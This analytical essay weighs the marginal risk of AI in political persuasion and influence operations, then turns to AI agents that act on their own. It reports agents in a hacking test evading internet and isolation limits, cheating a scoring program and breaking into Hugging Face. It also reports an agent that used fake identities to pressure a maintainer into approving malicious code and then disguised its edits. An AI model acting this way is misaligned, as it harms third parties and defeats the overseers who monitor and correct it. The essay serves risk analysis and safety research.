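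The last row describes someone who controls a chatbot people already use, or who can influence its answers. Chen, Kalla and Le warn about this because people increasingly ask AI systems about politics. A propagandist might also try to get material into the sources a chatbot consults. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini roughly 180 questions about the Israel-Hamas, Russia-Ukraine and China-Taiwan conflicts and told them to cite their sources. It found what it calls state-aligned propaganda in 57% of the answers.

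That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the count includes Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency along with Pravda and China Daily, and a chatbot may cite a source without adopting its view. To estimate AI's contribution, researchers would also have to compare the answers with what people would have found through a search engine. Still, being cited by a chatbot is a way around the attention limit, because the reader is already looking for an answer, and the cost calculation leaves this out.

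As with the canvassers, a lower price matters most to those with little money. If the original estimates are right, persuading 10,000 people would cost about $1 million with the advertisements and $530,000 with the chatbot. A small group with $600,000 could afford only the chatbot, and would still have to find enough people willing to talk to it.

### When voters know it is a machine

Campaigns also have to consider how people feel about being approached by AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that took the opposite side and wanted to talk. The conversation would be with either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and its stated aim was either to inform or to persuade.

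People in both countries rated a chatbot less acceptable than a human by a little over half a point on a seven-point scale, and thought worse of the organisation behind it by about half a point. They also saw the chatbot as a greater threat to their freedom of opinion and felt more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. The difference between chatbot and human was often largest when the aim was only to inform, which is a problem for civic groups that want to use AI to explain an election.

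But people in both countries were almost equally willing to take part with a chatbot or a human, and the results rule out a drop of more than about a fifth of a point for the chatbot. Willingness was already below the middle of the scale, perhaps because few people want to discuss an issue they care about with the other side at all. British participants who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot than other people.

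These are reactions to a written description, and people might behave differently when a real chatbot contacts them. If the results hold, dislike of AI damages a campaign's reputation without doing much to reduce its audience. A political party that has to face the same voters again would care about that, but a foreign propagandist using a false name has much less to lose. He can also hide his use of AI. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot introduced itself to some people as a human, and this made it no more or less persuasive. So a law requiring campaigns to disclose their use of AI might make people think worse of those that obey it, but on this evidence it would not make their chatbots less persuasive.

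### What propagandists have actually done

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three things that people often confuse in discussions of AI misuse. Plausibility means that a system can do the harmful task even once. Performance means how well it does the task, including whether it is cheaper or more reliable than the alternatives. Observed use means that people actually use it for that task. Sastry worked at OpenAI at the time.

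It is no longer in doubt that AI models could be used for political persuasion. In the November 2025 experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, a model refused to argue its assigned side in only one conversation. This shows that the models' safeguards allow ordinary political arguments, but it doesn't show that a propagandist would find the models worth using.

The experiments and the cost calculation are evidence about performance, as is a field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, in which researchers sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators. Their offices answered letters written by AI only slightly less often than letters written by people. Someone faking public opinion this way doesn't have to compete for attention, because legislators' offices already read their mail. But researchers can't test every use so directly. For example, it would be unethical to give a new model to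 Russia's Internet Research Agency to see what happens.

Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for rating the persuasion risk of its o1 model mainly by asking people how persuasive its messages seemed. Earlier research found that such ratings rarely match a message's effect on opinions, so they could make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. The same problem affects OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o with posts from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Chen and colleagues prefer Anthropic's method, which measured people's opinions before and after they read an argument, although they found parts of its design unclear.

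*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on a real operation. It found that DC Weekly's articles were as persuasive after the site adopted AI as before. The researchers examined nearly 23,000 articles, and the site's output doubled after the change, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*.

Comparing the same propagandists with and without AI is much closer to a counterfactual test than counting AI-written articles. The comparison is still imperfect, because the operators might also have hired more people or received more money when they adopted AI. And if Simon and his colleagues are right about attention, doubling the number of articles would not double the number of readers. The study is good evidence that AI can replace writers without making propaganda less convincing, but a rise in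 output alone doesn't show that the site influenced more people.

Most other reports show how common AI has become in influence operations. NBC News's *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) reports that the analytics company Graphika examined nine current operations, including some it linked to China and Russia, and found that all of them used AI for text, images, video or translation, often badly. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) reports that between March and June 2025 OpenAI shut down four operations linked to China that had used ChatGPT. The operators also used AI to work more efficiently.

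According to Wang's *Generative Propaganda Explained*, Taiwan's National Security Bureau reportedly detected more than 500,000 AI-made or manipulated posts linked to China in early 2025. That count doesn't measure how many people saw the posts, and half a million posts could reach fewer people than one popular video. It also doesn't show that AI provided uplift, since China and Russia ran large influence operations before they had AI.

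Goldstein and Sastry's framework is meant to estimate how likely misuse is, so it does not cover the effects of that misuse. A successful cyberattack usually harms someone, but a propagandist can use AI every day for a year without changing anyone's opinion. To judge influence operations, investigators would also need to know who saw the material and what those people would have believed without it.

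### Low reach or poor detection

Influence operations with tiny audiences were common before propagandists had chatbots. Lawfare describes a network linked to the American military that used front media outlets, coordinated tweets and fake people with AI-generated photographs, but attracted almost no engagement. If an AI-assisted operation also attracts almost nobody, AI has probably not solved the problem of finding an audience. It may still have saved the operators a good deal of money, so low reach doesn't mean zero uplift.

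Low observed reach may also reflect which operations get caught. Goldstein and Sastry warn that conclusions drawn from detected operations will be biased if undetected ones differ. There is good reason to expect that they do. Clumsy operations are easy to find because they repeat themselves and post in bulk, while a skilled operator who persuades people in private messages leaves much less for an outsider to notice.

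Suppose there are 15 clumsy operations that reach 1,000 people each and five skilled ones that reach 200,000 each. Investigators find 12 of the clumsy ones and one of the skilled ones. They would correctly report that 12 of the 13 operations they found had hardly any audience, but they would have missed about four fifths of the people reached. Finding the other three clumsy operations would give them more data and make the typical operation look even weaker.

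The organisations that might correct this each have only part of the evidence. An AI company can see what its customers ask a model to write, but often not where the text goes. A social media company can see how many people view a post but may not know that AI wrote it. If the operator runs an open-weight model on his own computers, no AI company sees the requests. American agencies have also become less able to help. Axios reported in August 2025 that the FBI, the State Department and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had all cut the offices that exchanged information about foreign influence operations with private companies.

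Poor detection can't explain every missing effect, however. An operation that regularly persuaded millions of people would be hard to hide, because some of them would keep the messages, complain or talk to journalists. Nobody has found one, which is fairly good evidence against a very large effect in the 2024 elections. It is weaker evidence against an effect on a few thousand voters in one close race, which a national poll would miss. It also can't rule out a larger effect now, because the models that clearly outperformed campaign advertisements came out after those elections.

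Platforms could learn more by comparing each operation before and after it adopts AI, as Wack and colleagues did, but counting real readers and replies as well as articles. If AI doubled an operation's output while its audience stayed the same, the sceptics would be right about what limits it. If the operation held more private conversations and more people kept replying, AI would be removing a limit that propagandists could previously overcome only by hiring more people.

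## When the AI system itself is the attacker

Every comparison so far has started with a person who wants to attack or persuade somebody and would use another method if AI were unavailable. But an AI system can also do harm that nobody running it asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Nobody at OpenAI would otherwise have hired a criminal to do this, so the price of hiring one is almost useless for measuring how much harm the agents added.

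Attacks by the AI system itself are a serious objection to the counterfactual uplift test. Ransomware for hire reduces the harm that AI adds only because criminals who can rent it would attack without AI. When a model attacks against its operators' wishes, the attack would not have happened without the model, however many tools are for sale. Existing defences still matter, because a company that has protected itself against criminals is also harder for an AI system to break into.

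### Why researchers listed the skills together

This kind of danger is one reason researchers list hacking and persuasion together. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing models for nine dangerous capabilities, starting with hacking, deception, and persuasion and manipulation. The researchers came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes.

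"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, persuasion and deception. People could misuse most of them, but the paper also covers models that do harm without anyone telling them to, and in that case the skills are closely connected. One of the nine is "self-proliferation", which includes a model's ability to break out of the computer system that contains it, for example by exploiting a software flaw or "suborning an engineer". A model might therefore escape through either hacking or persuasion, and deception could keep the people in charge from noticing. There is less reason to group these skills if the only concern is human attackers, because ransomware gangs and propagandists are usually different people with different aims.

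Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that people misuse it or that it is misaligned (behaves in ways its developers did not intend). This rule doesn't compare the model with what attackers can already get. Someone who counts only marginal risk might still accept it, because they also note that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail to cause harm on that scale. A model that could do so would probably be more capable than anything a criminal can buy.

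The paper also points out that a model may get a missing skill from people or other AI systems. An AI system that could not write ransomware might rent it, as criminal gangs do. The criminal market reduces how much AI adds to a human criminal's abilities, but it could make an AI system acting by itself more dangerous.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted separate tests for what a model can do and what it tends to do. An uplift trial measures only the first, because the human decides whether to attack. For a model acting by itself, the formula for expected harm needs another term:

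**Expected harm = runs × chance of an unauthorised attack × chance of success × harm per success**

### If nobody ran the model

Supporters of the counterfactual test can reply that it still works if the comparison is with nobody running the model. If OpenAI had not run its agents in July, they would not have broken into Hugging Face. Nearly all the harm therefore counts as added by AI. Koessler and colleagues reached the same result when they treated the baseline as zero for risks that AI creates. Murray and colleagues say in their December 2025 risk-modelling method that loss-of-control scenarios have no "baseline", so marginal risk applies "somewhat differently" to them.

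The reply is correct, but it makes the test nearly trivial. The test is meant to separate harm that a restriction could prevent from harm that would happen anyway, and when the AI system is the attacker, none of the harm would happen anyway. Every danger of this kind, from a brief website outage to a national blackout, would meet OpenAI's "net new" criterion as long as the outcome is described as something AI did unprompted. A company would have to decide which of these dangers matter by how severe and how likely they are, which amounts to judging total risk.

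The comparison is more useful when the alternative is running the same model more carefully. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the team had then stopped them, OpenAI could have run the test without the break-in. So most of the harm came from running the agents unmonitored. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. A company can weigh that extra computing against the harm it expects to prevent, without knowing about the market for ransomware.

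Developers can also choose not to run a model. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and later held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this type, which would put the burden of proof on the people who want to run the model.

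Competition between AI developers complicates this case differently from misuse, where an attacker can substitute one chatbot for another. If a rival's agents break into one company, OpenAI's agents could still break into another, so a pause at OpenAI would prevent harm even if its rivals continued.

However, a pause by one company might increase the risk from its rivals. Suppose two companies' models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster this year, so the total risk is 1.99%. If the more careful company pauses, its customers move to the other, which then runs many more agents, raising its risk to 1.6%. The pause reduces the total by only about 0.4 percentage points. If both companies paused, the total would fall to zero. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the competitive disadvantage of a later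 pause, in September, as a reason for common standards.

If nobody runs the model, it can't find flaws for defenders to repair, and nobody can learn from testing how it might misbehave. The comparison should also include these losses, which are the main reason to say "nearly all" of the harm counts as added rather than all of it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a very difficult set of hacking tasks. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions and shared what they found on an improvised message board. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI called these "dangerous actions that no human directed".

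The agents were trying to pass the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on every task, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. According to OpenAI, the program did not run the check they were trying to get past, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

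This attack would have been hard to predict from what an attacker stood to gain. Murray and colleagues based their estimate of how often a ransomware gang attacks partly on its working hours and need for income. The agents did not need money, and the data they were after was of little use to anyone not taking the test. The difficulty of their tasks was a better clue. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible, which might prevent some attacks of this kind without making the models worse at hacking.

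The agents also influenced one another. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to request access, another rejected the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). Persuasion experiments measure how well AI changes the minds of humans, so they would miss the "GO" exchange.

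### Fake identities and one software maintainer

Two weeks later, an agent did try to manipulate people. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs of a hacking test involving seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

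In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

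Going by these figures, Mythos 5 apparently took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). But the runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. AISI also traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by a single agent. The 21% is therefore a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

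The attack needed both hacking and persuasion, because the code had to be malicious to do damage and a human had to approve it before it could enter the project. Murray and colleagues warn that one capability may be below the level of concern until it is considered together with another.

| Invented model | Malicious code works | Maintainer approves it | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak at both | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
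| Better at hacking | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Better at persuasion | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Better at both | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Better hacking alone adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of success, and better persuasion alone adds 1.8. Together they add 9.8, because the two probabilities multiply. If a company's limit were 5%, an assessor who tested each skill improvement while leaving the other skill weak would pass a model that exceeds the limit.

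Real assessments could easily make this mistake. AISI's practice networks contain nobody to deceive, and the persuasion experiments measure changes in political opinions or small donations, so neither tests whether an AI system can get a suspicious programmer to approve code. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate areas, and an agent that deceives a maintainer to plant malicious code could belong in all three.

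A company may not need a separate threshold for persuasion if its hacking test covers the whole attack, including the people who have to be fooled, because that test would detect the combination of hacking and persuasion. Criminals have long combined hacking with deception, as in phishing emails, so a gang that is already good at fooling people may need only technical help from AI. The combination matters more when the AI acts by itself, since it has no human partner to supply the missing skill, although it might hire one. In AISI's case, the persuasion failed, but that was one maintainer's decision, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

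### How far the test conditions explain it

Neither incident happened in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against harmful hacking. It had not told them to avoid social engineering. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond what AISI intended. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI is also unsure when the agent treated the situation as real and when it treated it as a fictional test.

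OpenAI had left out many of its usual protections too. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But ordinary use involves far more runs. If 20% of test runs led to an attack, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.2%, and 10,000 runs at that rate would produce 20 attacks, as many as 100 test runs. The rate in ordinary use is probably even lower, since few customers ask for help with a nearly impossible hacking task.

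Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind these incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She is more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents the tools to do harm. The ordinary counterfactual test applies again to those people, because they could have used other tools. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that the incidents had different causes, but in each case nobody was monitoring the agents properly.

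Mitchell and Martin may both be right about who is to blame, but that doesn't supply the missing baseline. The people who ran these tests wanted a measurement and would not have attacked Hugging Face or the open-source project without AI. The agents' motives make no difference either. OpenAI said its models acted without malicious intent (Fortune, 2026), but they still broke into the victim's systems.

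The conditions were unusual, so products on sale may not behave this way. The risk from AI companies' own work is harder to dismiss, because companies first run their most capable models in tests and training. OpenAI partly anticipated this in 2025, when it required safeguards during development for any model at its Critical level, "irrespective of deployment plans". By November 2026 it had gone further, saying that the responsible way to train frontier models was with no live internet access.

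Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that better test conditions won't be enough. He told Scientific American that AI companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this behaviour and still can't. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. A log would be much more useful for estimating risk if it also recorded how many similar runs ended without incident.
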